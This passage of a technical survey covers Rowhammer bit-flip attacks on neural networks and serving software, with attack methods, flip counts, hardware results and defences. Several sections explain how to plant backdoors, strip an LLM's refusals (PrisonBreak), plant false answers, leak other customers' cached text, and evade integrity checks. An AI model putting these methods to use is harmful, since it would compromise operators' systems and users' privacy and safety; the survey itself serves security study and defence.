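The direction of the flip matters. Nearly all weights in a neural network have a magnitude below 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 in the floating-point formats above. Making such a weight enormous requires flipping that bit to 1, which can't happen if its memory cell can only change from 1 to 0.

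The positions of weak cells also differ between chips, even those of the same model from the same manufacturer. An attacker therefore can't use a list of weak cells from another machine and has to test the one that will run the model. According to Roy and colleagues, the pattern on a given chip becomes reproducible after hammering through 200 to 500 refresh cycles. Some systems scramble stored data differently after each restart, which can reverse the direction of the flips, but Yao and colleagues found that the positions stayed the same.

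Hammering can flip other weak cells in the row. An unplanned flip in a weight's exponent could ruin the model and reveal the attack.

### DeepHammer and the destruction of accuracy

Early attacks on neural networks used these flips to make a model useless. Random flips do little harm to quantized models. When Yao and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

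The DeepHammer attack chooses which bits to flip. It uses the gradient of the model's error to estimate which flips would do the most damage, then considers only those that weak memory cells on the target machine can produce. After selecting a flip, it repeats the search on the damaged model. Across 12 network architectures and four datasets of images or speech, between 2 and 24 flips reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Flipping the bits took minutes. The attacker needs to know the weights, which is realistic when a service runs a public model.

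Precise flips mattered even when the goal was only to damage the model, because extra flips outside the chosen set sometimes reduced the damage. Yao and colleagues therefore arranged the data in neighbouring memory rows to protect the bits they did not want to change.

DeepHammer showed that an attacker could flip several chosen bits of a model in a real machine. The attack leaves the model guessing at random on every input, which will soon attract attention. It isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger. Planting a backdoor requires flipping different bits, but the same hammering and placement methods work.

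### Defences in ordinary memory

Since DDR4, most memory chips have included target row refresh, which detects rows that a program activates unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, around 16 per bank in some designs, so attackers also activate decoy rows to take up that capacity. Hu and colleagues report that one such attack, TRRespass, caused flips on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules. A later attack, Blacksmith, activated the rows meant to cause flips more often than the decoys and produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

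DDR5 looked much safer at first. Guo and colleagues recount that ZenHammer, the first successful attack on it, worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses found that more frequent refreshes and the memory controller's behaviour had made it harder to activate a row often enough to flip bits, though the cells themselves were no sturdier than before. Another attack, Phoenix, overcame these obstacles and produced reliable flips on DDR5.

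The standards for newer memory include stronger measures. Refresh management gives a chip extra time for protective refreshes when activity is high, and per-row activation counting keeps a count for every row, so decoys can't displace the rows that need tracking. However, according to Hu and colleagues, recent research shows that processors with DDR5 don't use refresh management.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits alongside the data and uses them to repair flips after they happen. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit in each small block and detects two. Three flips can look like a single error elsewhere in the block, and the memory then "corrects" a healthy bit and reports success. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that got past ECC on DDR3 and, in a study of servers titled ECC.fail, on DDR4. It also cites attacks that got past the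 correction built into DDR5 chips. ECC still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker needs several weak cells in the same block.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics processors, which have their own memory, and until 2025 nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, they obtained eight flips across four memory banks. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single FP16 weight cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025).

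Three more attacks followed in the spring of 2026. Hu and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of their target and tested 25 cards from two NVIDIA generations, Ampere and Ada. Nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and a third attack, GeForge, also targeted the A6000. All three groups assumed that ECC was off. GDDR6 cards normally ship with it off because it can slow the card by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers also left it off by default.

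These attacks flip bits in page tables, which record the parts of the card's memory that each program may use. A suitable flip gives the attacker's program access to its own page tables, and through them to all of the card's memory. This removes most of the limits on bit-flip attacks against models, because the attacker can then write any value to any weight without finding a weak memory cell where that weight is stored. In one GPUBreach demonstration, the attacker changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which performs matrix calculations. The accuracy of models using the library fell from as much as 80% to zero, although their weights were unchanged.

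The GPUThor attack, announced in August 2026, greatly increased the number of flips. Graphics processors merge repeated reads of the same row, so earlier attempts to hammer one row harder than the decoys failed. Lin and colleagues prevented the merging by spreading the reads across separate groups of threads and different parts of the row. They also found that the memory applies its protective refreshes only about once every 72 refresh intervals, and timed the hammering to match. The table uses their comparison of flips with ECC off.

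| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The paper reports up to 500 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer, but these headline figures compare results on the A5000 with older results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, going by the table, it produces about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer. That falls to about 57 times using the figure of around 2,000 flips per gigabyte that Hu and colleagues report for their own attack.

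### What ECC stopped

ECC blocked the earlier attacks on graphics cards because their flips were too sparse for two to fall in the same block. NVIDIA's version appears to protect each 16-byte block of data with one byte of check bits. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within such blocks across the four cards. Both triple flips were on the A5000.

Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for their own A6000, since the other three cards were rented. In four banks of that card, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one triple flip that ECC miscorrected without raising an alarm. A detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, which is enough to disrupt a service. But the shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and a program can keep using the corrupted data until it finishes. That was long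 enough to gain administrator rights over the whole computer if the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. With the single undetected error, the attack succeeded even with the IOMMU on.

ECC remains a serious obstacle to altering a model's weights by flipping bits. It corrects single flips, and a double flip shuts the model down almost at once. Only a triple flip could leave a lasting change, and triple flips are very rare. An attacker with administrator rights doesn't need bit flips and can replace the weights the next time the model loads.

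The evidence covers a limited range of hardware. GPUThor produced no flips on the tested cards with HBM, the memory in data-centre processors such as the A100 and H100, or on those with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. These memories aren't necessarily immune. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, so the cards may be protected by defences that nobody has yet learned to evade.

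NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. The company now recommends ECC together with the IOMMU and says that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, according to a bulletin from OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress, but Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising.

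## Planting a backdoor in an image classifier with a few bit flips

DeepHammer needed at most 24 flips to reduce a classifier to random guessing. Planting a backdoor is harder because the classifier must still label ordinary images correctly, so the flips must have almost no effect unless the image contains a particular pattern. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers reduced the number of flips needed from hundreds to one, though some of the low counts depend on flips that attackers can hardly ever produce in real memory.

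### Fitting the trigger to the flips

The attacker looks for a trigger and a set of flips that together make this quantity small:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(F(x), y) + α × CE(F(x′), t)

F is the classifier after the flips, and it can differ from the original in only a few bits. The first cross-entropy term keeps F accurate on ordinary images x, the second makes it assign the attacker's label t to marked images x′, and α sets the balance between them. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss, and other attacks use close variants.

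An attacker who can flip only a few bits chooses trigger pixels that strongly activate a unit already in the network, then flips bits so that this unit pushes the output towards the attacker's chosen class. The trigger has to suit the existing network because a few flips can't make it recognise a new pattern. A backdoor learned from doctored training images can use almost any trigger, because training adjusts all the weights to recognise it.

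Suppose a unit just before the last layer normally outputs 0.1. Its weight is 0.75 for the attacker's class and 0.8 for another class. A bit flip doubles the 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises the unit's output to 10. The table shows what the unit adds to each class's score.

| | Ordinary image | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Other class | 0.08 | 8 |
| Attacker's class before the flip | 0.075 | 7.5 |
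| Attacker's class after the flip | 0.15 | 15 |

The flip adds only 0.075 to a score on an ordinary image, which will rarely change the label. Without the flip, the trigger raises both classes' scores but leaves the other class ahead. With the flip and the trigger together, the attacker's class leads by 7.

### From hundreds of flips to twelve in simulation

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) described the first attack of this kind, the Targeted Bit Trojan, in *TBT*. It works on 8-bit classifiers and changes only the last layer. The attacker ranks that layer's inputs by their influence on the chosen class, then adjusts the pixels of a small patch to push the top-ranked inputs towards 10. Next, the attacker uses gradient descent to change the weights between those inputs and the class. Comparing the old and new weights bit by bit shows which bits to flip.

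The weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 occupy 88 million bits. Flipping 84 of them made the model assign the attacker's label to 92% of marked images. That is the paper's headline result, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 82.3%, which an operator might well notice. A version with 413 flips kept clean accuracy at 89.1% and succeeded on 93.2% of marked images. The attack did badly on photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.9% and the success rate was only 73.8%.

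The attack in *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) searches every layer for one weight at a time. It scores each weight by multiplying its gradient by the amount the weight could rise without exceeding the largest weight, since a larger value would change the quantization scale. It takes the weight with the highest score, tries 20 values across the allowed range and keeps the best. It repeats this until at least 94% of marked images get the attacker's label. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 12 flips gave a success rate of 97.9% and lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 90.3%. For one target class, four flips in a single weight were enough.

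Part of ProFlip's success comes from the trigger alone. The attacker trains the patch both to excite particular units and to push the unmodified network towards the chosen label. Before any flips, the patch succeeded 51% of the time on ResNet-18 and 85% of the time on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16. On the VGG-16, 16 flips then raised the rate to 94.8%. Larger patches needed fewer flips. A patch covering 6% of the image needed 42, and one covering 12% needed three.

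### The limits of real memory

Both attacks assume that the attacker can flip any bit, but weak cells are so sparse that Tol and colleagues plan for only one chosen flip per page. They estimate about a 3% chance of finding a page suited to two chosen flips in 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory. Even that is an overestimate, because it assumes roughly three times as many weak cells per page as they found on average.

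The Targeted Bit Trojan fails under these conditions because it puts all its flips in the last layer, which fits into a single page in small CIFAR-10 classifiers. On a ResNet-20, only one of the 44 flips it needed was possible, so its success rate fell from 95.4% in simulation to 4.7%. ProFlip uses fewer flips but packs them even more tightly. Its 12 flips in the ResNet-18 fall in two 8-bit weights, five in one and seven in the other. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* reports the same problem with earlier attacks on quantized vision transformers, whose flips lie less than one page apart.

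Tol and colleagues built the limit into the search. They divide the weights into one group per flip, each covering at least one full page, and pick the weight with the largest gradient in each group. Training then alternates between adjusting the trigger and these weights. Every 100 steps, the software reduces each weight's change to a single bit by keeping only the highest bit that changed. For example, if training moved a weight from 1101 to 1010 in binary, the software would set it to 1001. The loss jumps after each reduction and falls again as training continues.

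The table compares simulation with real memory for 8-bit classifiers. All figures except the number of flips are percentages.

| Images | Classifier | Flips | Accuracy before attack | Simulated accuracy | Simulated success | Accuracy on real memory | Success on real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 10 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 95 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
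| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 1,463 | 73.3 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1,475 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 98.2 | 68.9 | 96.2 |

Accuracy and attack success were both one or two points lower on real memory than in simulation, probably because hammering also flipped a few unplanned bits in each page. The paper's introduction lists over 91% accuracy and 94% success on ResNet-20 as results from real memory, but those are the simulated figures.

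The ten flips were made in ResNet-20, which has 2.2 million bits and is a fortieth of the size of ResNet-18. ProFlip attacked ResNet-18 with 12 simulated flips, but an attack that stayed within the memory's limits needed 99 on the same network. More flips mainly make the attack take longer. Hammering one row took 0.4 seconds, so 99 flips would take about 40 seconds and 1,475 about ten minutes.

### One flip in a full-precision classifier

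Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one with an attack called OneFlip. It flips an exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight, but never the highest exponent bit, because flipping that bit would ruin the classifier.

A suitable weight is positive, has a 0 in the top exponent bit and has exactly one 0 among the other seven exponent bits. Changing the 0 among those seven to a 1 always produces a value from 1 up to 2. The example above, in which 0.75 becomes 1.5, comes from OneFlip. Similarly, 0.3 becomes 1.2 and 0.1 becomes 1.6, but 0.2 doesn't qualify because it has two zeros among those seven bits. Most weights in a last layer are smaller than 1, so the altered weight is usually larger than the weights connecting the same unit to other classes.

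In OneFlip, the attacker looks for usable bit flips before designing the trigger, whereas in the two simulated attacks the trigger comes first. The attacker tests each suitable weight in the last layer and keeps those whose flip lowers accuracy by at most 0.1% on 1,024 ordinary images. For each unit that feeds a remaining weight, the attacker trains a faint pattern that makes the unit respond strongly, then keeps only the pairs of weight and pattern that work on all the sample images.

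| Images | Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy lost, in points | Success | Success of the trigger without the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.3% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.7% |

On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.06 points. Unlike ProFlip's patch, the trigger has little effect without the flip.

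OneFlip also gives the attacker many weights to choose from. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, 789 of the last layer's 5,120 weights have a suitable bit pattern, including at least 69 for every class. Li and colleagues found 11,660 cells on two test machines that could flip from 0 to 1, the direction the attack needs. If those cells are spread evenly, any one target bit has about a one-in-six chance of matching a cell on a given machine, so with dozens of usable weights, at least one match is almost certain.

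Retraining the classifier weakens the attack but may not stop it. After one to five further rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the average success rate across all pairs of weight and trigger fell to about 13%, but the best pair still reached 99.9%. The attacker gets that result by also trying the other lower exponent bits of each chosen weight. Li and colleagues argue that this is easy because the bits are adjacent in memory. However, vulnerable memory cells are rarely adjacent, so each attempt would probably require moving the data to a different page and hammering again. The attacker would also have to find the best pair without seeing the new weights.

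Two other attacks use a single flip. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who takes part in training and moves the model close to a decision boundary. The flip then changes the label of one chosen image, so there is no reusable trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in quantized classifiers, with an average success rate of 98.9%. The paper's counts of vulnerable memory cells on two machines match OneFlip's exactly, both in total and in each flip direction. The two papers therefore probably share one set of memory measurements and shouldn't count as independent evidence that the hardware step works.

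### Designing a backdoor for one memory module

OneFlip's published figures are for a classifier in which exactly one bit has changed. Roy and colleagues measured the effect of hammering that also flips the other weak cells in the same page. They tested three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers with CIFAR-10 classifiers. Before the attack, ResNet-20 was 90.2% accurate and VGG-16 93.3%. The table gives OneFlip's results in percent.

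| Module | Pages with vulnerable cells | ResNet-20 success | ResNet-20 accuracy | VGG-16 success | VGG-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1 | – | – | 77.3 | 75.2 |
| Micron | 36.7 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 85.6 | 52.5 |
| Samsung | 60.9 | 66.7 | 64.2 | 70.1 | 66.7 |

For ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, Roy and colleagues say only that OneFlip performs well. In the other cases, the unplanned flips did serious damage. The number of vulnerable pages doesn't fully predict the harm, since VGG-16 lost more accuracy on the Micron module than on the Samsung one.

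The test put OneFlip at some disadvantage. Roy and colleagues gave every attack the same square patch of 10 by 10 pixels, although OneFlip normally designs the shape of its trigger too. They also hammered for 500 refresh cycles, long enough to flip the weak cells reliably. An attacker with hundreds of possible weights to target could look for a memory page with few other weak cells. Even so, an attack designed to flip one bit can flip many more in practice.

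The ROBBIN attack starts from a map of the memory cells that flip in the target machine. The attacker first makes a trigger by a standard method. The software then scores how much each model page could help the backdoor if it were placed on each vulnerable memory page. Starting with the most promising model page, it simulates all the flips that each of the 20 best memory pages would cause, including the unwanted ones. It chooses the memory page that raises the backdoor's success rate most without pushing accuracy below a set limit. If none helps, it puts the model page on a memory page without vulnerable cells.

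ROBBIN succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, for both classifiers and both 8-bit and 32-bit weights. On the 8-bit ResNet-20, it left average accuracy at 85.4%, about five points below the original. Tol and colleagues' attack succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on the same classifier and left average accuracy at 80.4%. On the 8-bit VGG-16, accuracy was similar after both attacks, but Tol and colleagues' attack succeeded only about 63% of the time.

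ROBBIN doesn't minimize the number of bit flips. It flipped 70 to 86 bits in the 8-bit ResNet-20, spread over 13 to 16 pages, and 201 to 434 bits in the VGG-16. Much of its success comes from the trigger patch. Without any flips, the patch fooled the 8-bit ResNet-20 62% of the time and the 32-bit version 49% of the time.

On ImageNet, an 8-bit ResNet-50 gave the attacker's label to 97.7% of marked images, while its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. Tol and colleagues list an accuracy of 76.1% for an untouched ResNet-50, so Roy and colleagues may be using a more lenient measure or an easier set of images.

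An operator could defend the model with the same map of vulnerable memory pages that the attack uses. When Roy and colleagues kept the model off all the vulnerable pages of the Micron module, the attack's success rate fell to that of the trigger alone and accuracy returned to about 91%. The operator would need a complete map and would have to keep the model out of 7% to 61% of memory, depending on the module.

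### How often the conditions coincide

All these attacks need the model's exact weights, but companies often adapt a public classifier to their own categories, usually by replacing the last layer. OneFlip and the Targeted Bit Trojan alter that layer, so the public weights would be of little use for either attack.

The attacker also needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, and that machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer. The 20 chips that Tol and colleagues compared averaged between about one and 109 vulnerable cells per page. Finding the vulnerable cells in 128 megabytes took them 94 minutes, though an attacker only has to do this once per machine. The two conditions tend not to occur together. The hardware tests used desktop computers, which seldom run strangers' programs alongside a valuable model. Shared servers do, but they usually have ECC memory, which corrects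 single flips. In principle, a malicious web page could run the attack on a desktop. Tol and colleagues include this in their threat model but did not test it.

The tests also kept the classifier in main memory and ran it on the main processor. *BridgeHammer* (2026) considers chips in which the processor and a built-in graphics unit share memory. The processor loads the weights and the graphics unit reads the same copy, so an attacker can try to corrupt that copy from the processor's side.

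Finally, the attacker must get the trigger into an image that the classifier will process. This is easy for someone who uploads pictures to a moderation service, but harder when the images come from a camera the attacker doesn't control. The experiments added triggers to digital images, so they don't show whether a printed trigger would work.

An attacker who has the weights and can alter the image often doesn't need a backdoor, because small changes calculated for that image can usually fool an unprotected classifier without any bit flips. A backdoor is worth planting when one fixed pattern has to work on any image. Li and colleagues compared OneFlip with a universal pattern calculated for the unmodified classifier, and the universal pattern succeeded only 29% to 56% of the time.

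Few targets are likely to meet all these conditions. Li and colleagues say of their own attack that "the practical risk remains low" because companies keep many models private and sharing a machine with the target is difficult. The most likely target is probably a long-running service that uses an unmodified public classifier on a shared machine without ECC memory.

### A clean file and a corrupted copy

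Because the file on disk stays clean, an auditor who loads it on another machine and runs a backdoor detector will test a model without a backdoor. Checks on the running copy could find the flips, but operators usually run them at intervals, and an attacker can attack between checks.

Reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor, but restarting the program may not. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and Tol and colleagues flip bits in this stored copy. The operating system doesn't detect the change, because no program wrote to the file. So it never saves the corrupted version to disk, but gives that version to the next program that opens the file. The backdoor lasts until the system discards the stored copy or the machine restarts.

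The attacker then has to repeat the hammering, though not the mapping. An attacker can avoid this by flipping bits near the end of training, because the training software then saves the altered weights to disk. This makes the backdoor permanent, but anyone who inspects the file can look for it.

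## Bit flips against language models and the software that serves them

Most published bit-flip attacks on language models have no trigger, unlike the bit-flip backdoors in image classifiers. Some remove the model's refusals for every request, and others make all its answers useless. An attack that changes the answers to a few chosen questions comes closer to a backdoor, because those questions act as triggers.

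Newer attacks flip bits outside the weights, in data the software stores while the model answers or in the code that runs the model. Most of these attacks have no trigger either, but they exploit the same difference between the model somebody tested and the one that runs.

### Removing refusals

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) removed the refusals of ten open language models by flipping 5 to 25 bits in each. When the flips were made in software, the models complied with 80% to 98% of harmful test requests and kept most of their general ability. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer flips. The attacker normally needs the exact weights, although some flips also worked on other models with the same architecture and original training.

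Coalson and colleagues then produced the flips on real hardware, an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card with error correction off. They had only two usable weak memory cells, but five models still complied with 69% to 91% of the requests. The altered models comply with harmful requests from anyone, so sending a few as a test to the running model would expose the attack.

### Changing the answers to two questions

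TFL, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, is a more selective attack. They picked false answers to two questions, who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the world's highest. For Qwen3-8B, the false answers were William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo.

The search adds one flip at a time. Its loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the words of the false answer, so the rest of the reply can stay the same. Among the 100 most promising flips, the search looks for one that makes the false answer more likely without much harm to the model's performance on unrelated material. It rules out flips that would push a weight outside the range of values in its layer, because extreme values can crash the model.

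The table gives results for 8-bit models, with scores in percent. The last column gives the same models' trivia scores from Guo and colleagues' test of PrisonBreak, which used 50 flips.

| Model | Flips in TFL | Reading | Maths | Trivia | Trivia after PrisonBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 13 | 56 | 65 | 36 | 61 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4 | 76 | 81 | 48 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 7 | 62 | 65 | 52 | 71 |

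Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but their comparison leaves out the scores of the untouched models. The last column suggests considerable harm to general knowledge. PrisonBreak is unlikely to have improved the models' trivia scores, so TFL probably lowered those scores by at least 19 to 25 points, if the tests were run in the same way. Guo and colleagues also fault earlier attacks for never producing the chosen false answers, although those attacks had other aims.

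Plausible false answers are much easier to plant than unrelated ones. In Qwen3-8B, planting the name of William Henry Harrison, a U.S. president, took one bit flip, while planting the unrelated name "Sakiko" took eight. Planting unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and lowered the reading score to 52%.

The paper tests only two questions and gives no results for reworded versions of them, so it is unclear whether the trigger is the exact wording or the whole subject. If it is the whole subject, more users would set off the backdoor and somebody would notice it sooner.

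The hardware evidence is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million weak cells in a desktop computer's DDR3 memory and report using Rowhammer to make the flips there. They also tested a DDR4 module. But the desktop's two 4-gigabyte modules hold only about half of the 16 gigabytes that an 8-billion-weight model takes in BF16. The paper gives no separate scores measured after hammering, so the figures in the table are best read as results for simulated flips.

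### What an attacker without gradients or data still needs

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that it describes as needing no gradients, data or weights. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or data, but does need to run public text through a public model with the same architecture. The method picks the layer that most changes the spread of the signals, then ranks that layer's weights by their size multiplied by the strength of the incoming signal, much as the pruning method Wanda does. It then tries bit flips on the public model and keeps the most damaging ones.

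The attacker must therefore know the architecture, have a public model that resembles the victim's, and find out where the victim's weights are in memory. The central claim is also largely untested. In the experiments, flips chosen with one set of questions ruined the same public models' performance on other tasks, but the paper reports no test on a privately fine-tuned model whose weights the attacker had not seen.

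Almalky and colleagues used between 1 and 24 bit flips to reduce four 4-bit models to roughly random guessing on multiple-choice tests. This breaks the models but does not create a backdoor. A targeted version of the attack aimed at one answer option and succeeded at least 90% of the time on three models, but it used the test questions to choose the flips. The paper reports no hardware experiment, so all these flips were simulated.

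### Why a weight checksum misses the other attacks

An operator can look for flipped weights with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the bits in the model's weights. Changing even one bit almost certainly changes the checksum. Recalculating the checksum on the copy in memory would reveal the flips in the attacks above.

The remaining attacks don't change the weights, so the checksum of the weights still matches. A checksum can't verify the data that the model produces while answering, because that data changes with every request and the operator has no correct value to compare it with. Program code stays the same between requests, but a checksum of the weights doesn't cover it.

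### One flip in the memory of earlier tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps a key-value cache, which stores two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for every earlier token at each layer.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) flip one bit in a value belonging to the last token of the prompt. The flip can make that value so large that it dominates the calculation of the answer. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on four sets of multiple-choice or classification questions, then tested the attack on the fine-tuned models. To find the positions to flip, they used the public versions of the models and questions from a different set.

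In every case, the flip made the fine-tuned model choose the attacker's option at least 97% of the time. This is stronger evidence than *Invisible Hands* provides that an attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. The figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the best of several candidate positions for each option. The models also chose from at most six options, so the results don't show that one flip could insert a sentence of the attacker's choice into a free-form reply.

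Al Nahian and colleagues call the attack a Trojan, another word for a backdoor, and treat the bit flip as its trigger. The attack is closer to sabotaging a single request than to planting a backdoor, because nothing stays hidden in the model between requests and the attacker has to cause a new flip at the right moment each time.

Most of the results in *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) come from simulated flips. The paper reports that a physical flip on an A6000 also steered Llama 3.1 every time. But the attack flips the top exponent bit, and the one reproducible flip that the paper describes in detail changes a different bit. The paper also describes the hardware work as a separate repeat of the GPUHammer benchmark. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone has carried out the whole attack on real hardware.

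### Reading from another customer's cache

Serving programs such as vLLM divide the cache that their customers share into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keep a table of which blocks belong to each request. The attack in *BlockJack* flips a bit in this table, so it too leaves the cached numbers unchanged. Suppose the table points one customer's request to block 4 (0100 in binary), and another customer's text is in block 6 (0110). A single flip turns the 4 into a 6, and the model then reads the second customer's text as part of the first customer's request.

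If the flip changes the attacker's table, the reply the attacker receives can reveal the victim's text. In one example, someone who asked about flu received advice on another user's lung cancer. If the flip changes the victim's table, the attacker's text can shape the victim's answer. Before one such flip, the model told a user with crushing chest pain and a numb arm to seek help immediately. Afterward, it suggested that food and stress might be to blame, because the attacker had described those symptoms.

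Simulated flips caused text to leak in all seven models tested. Wang and colleagues also ran 248 medical cases in which the attacker described a mild form of the victim's complaint. In 5% to 41% of cases, the altered reply recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the question. The share depended on the model tested and on which of five other language models graded the replies.

They then used real Rowhammer flips on a desktop with DDR4 memory, running a small Llama model on the main processor. Text leaked in three of ten attempts, each lasting up to 90 minutes, and the victim's answer changed in eight of ten. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the researchers could use privileged software to place the table on a weak memory cell and could pause the server while hammering. Without that software, placement had worked in only 12% of tries. They did not test physical flips in a graphics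 card's memory.

An attacker can most easily choose a particular victim on a newly started server, where the block numbers are predictable. Once the server has used every block, this prediction method fails, and a flip may expose or alter the request of a customer the attacker did not target. The graph backdoors of Küchler and colleagues also move data between customers, but they require an edited model file. The bit-flip attack works with a clean file and has no trigger, so it exploits a fault in the serving system rather than a backdoor in the model. The developers of vLLM and Sonar, a related program, confirmed the weakness and wrote patches that compare each table entry with a separate record.

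### Flips in the program code

In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked the instructions in compiled neural networks. They studied 16 programs, built from three network designs with the compilers TVM and Glow, and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program. On real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a classifier to random guessing. Quantization makes attacks on the weights harder, but it gave little protection against this attack on the instructions.

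The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights. Two models with the same structure can share the same compiled instructions, so the attacker can build similar models and look for bits that are vulnerable in all of them. *ObfusBFA* (2025) notes that one flip in a common library can disrupt every neural network program that uses it.

In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) brought this kind of attack to language models by targeting PyTorch's just-in-time compiler, which prepares optimized code while the model is in use. The main processor selects which compiled version to run and sends the work to the graphics card. The selection depends on conditional jumps, which are instructions that choose between two paths. On ordinary PC processors, "jump if less than or equal" and "jump if greater" differ by one bit, so a flip can make the program take the wrong path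 without crashing.

The researchers produced these flips with Rowhammer on a desktop with DDR4 memory and no error correction. Each of four models wrote gibberish after one flip. A flip elsewhere left the answers identical but made them take 97 to 125 times as long. Qwen3-8B, for example, took 106 seconds instead of 0.85 to give the same reply. Checking answers for errors would miss the slowdown, but measuring response times would reveal it immediately. Neither effect is a backdoor, because both appear without a trigger.

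This attacker needs to know the software but nothing about the model, and several of the flips worked on all four models. Wang and colleagues studied PyTorch 2.9.1. An update can move the vulnerable instructions, so the attacker has to repeat the analysis for each version.

The researchers also tested the attack against LM-Fix, a defence that detects and repairs flipped weights, on a smaller Qwen3 model. LM-Fix found and repaired all four flips they made in the weights, but with it running, one flip in the program code still made the model 184 times slower.

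## Which checks catch which attack

A deployer who trusts somebody else's test of a model relies on a short argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. Somebody tested the published model and found nothing wrong.
2. Quantization, conversion, compilation and loading preserve a model's behaviour.
3. Nobody changed the model in any other way between the test and its use.
4. The running model is therefore safe.

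It is reasonable to assume that the steps after training preserve an ordinary model's behaviour, because they usually change its accuracy by a few points at most. That evidence doesn't cover models designed to change during those steps. Quantization-conditioned backdoors, and similar backdoors for pruning, fine-tuning and compilation, can change a model's behaviour even when everyone who handles the published model is honest. In attacks that use tampered rounding, edited graphs, malicious compilers or bit flips, someone alters the model after it is published.

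Tian and colleagues compare their attack to "time-of-check, time-of-use" flaws, security bugs in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The comparison fits bit flips exactly. With a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the deployer unknowingly makes the change for the attacker by quantizing the model.

Defenders can use two kinds of check. An integrity check tests whether a file or running model is the one somebody approved, and a behaviour check runs the model and examines its answers.

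### Signatures and hashes

A publisher can calculate a hash, a kind of checksum, for each file and sign the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the list and that the files still match it.

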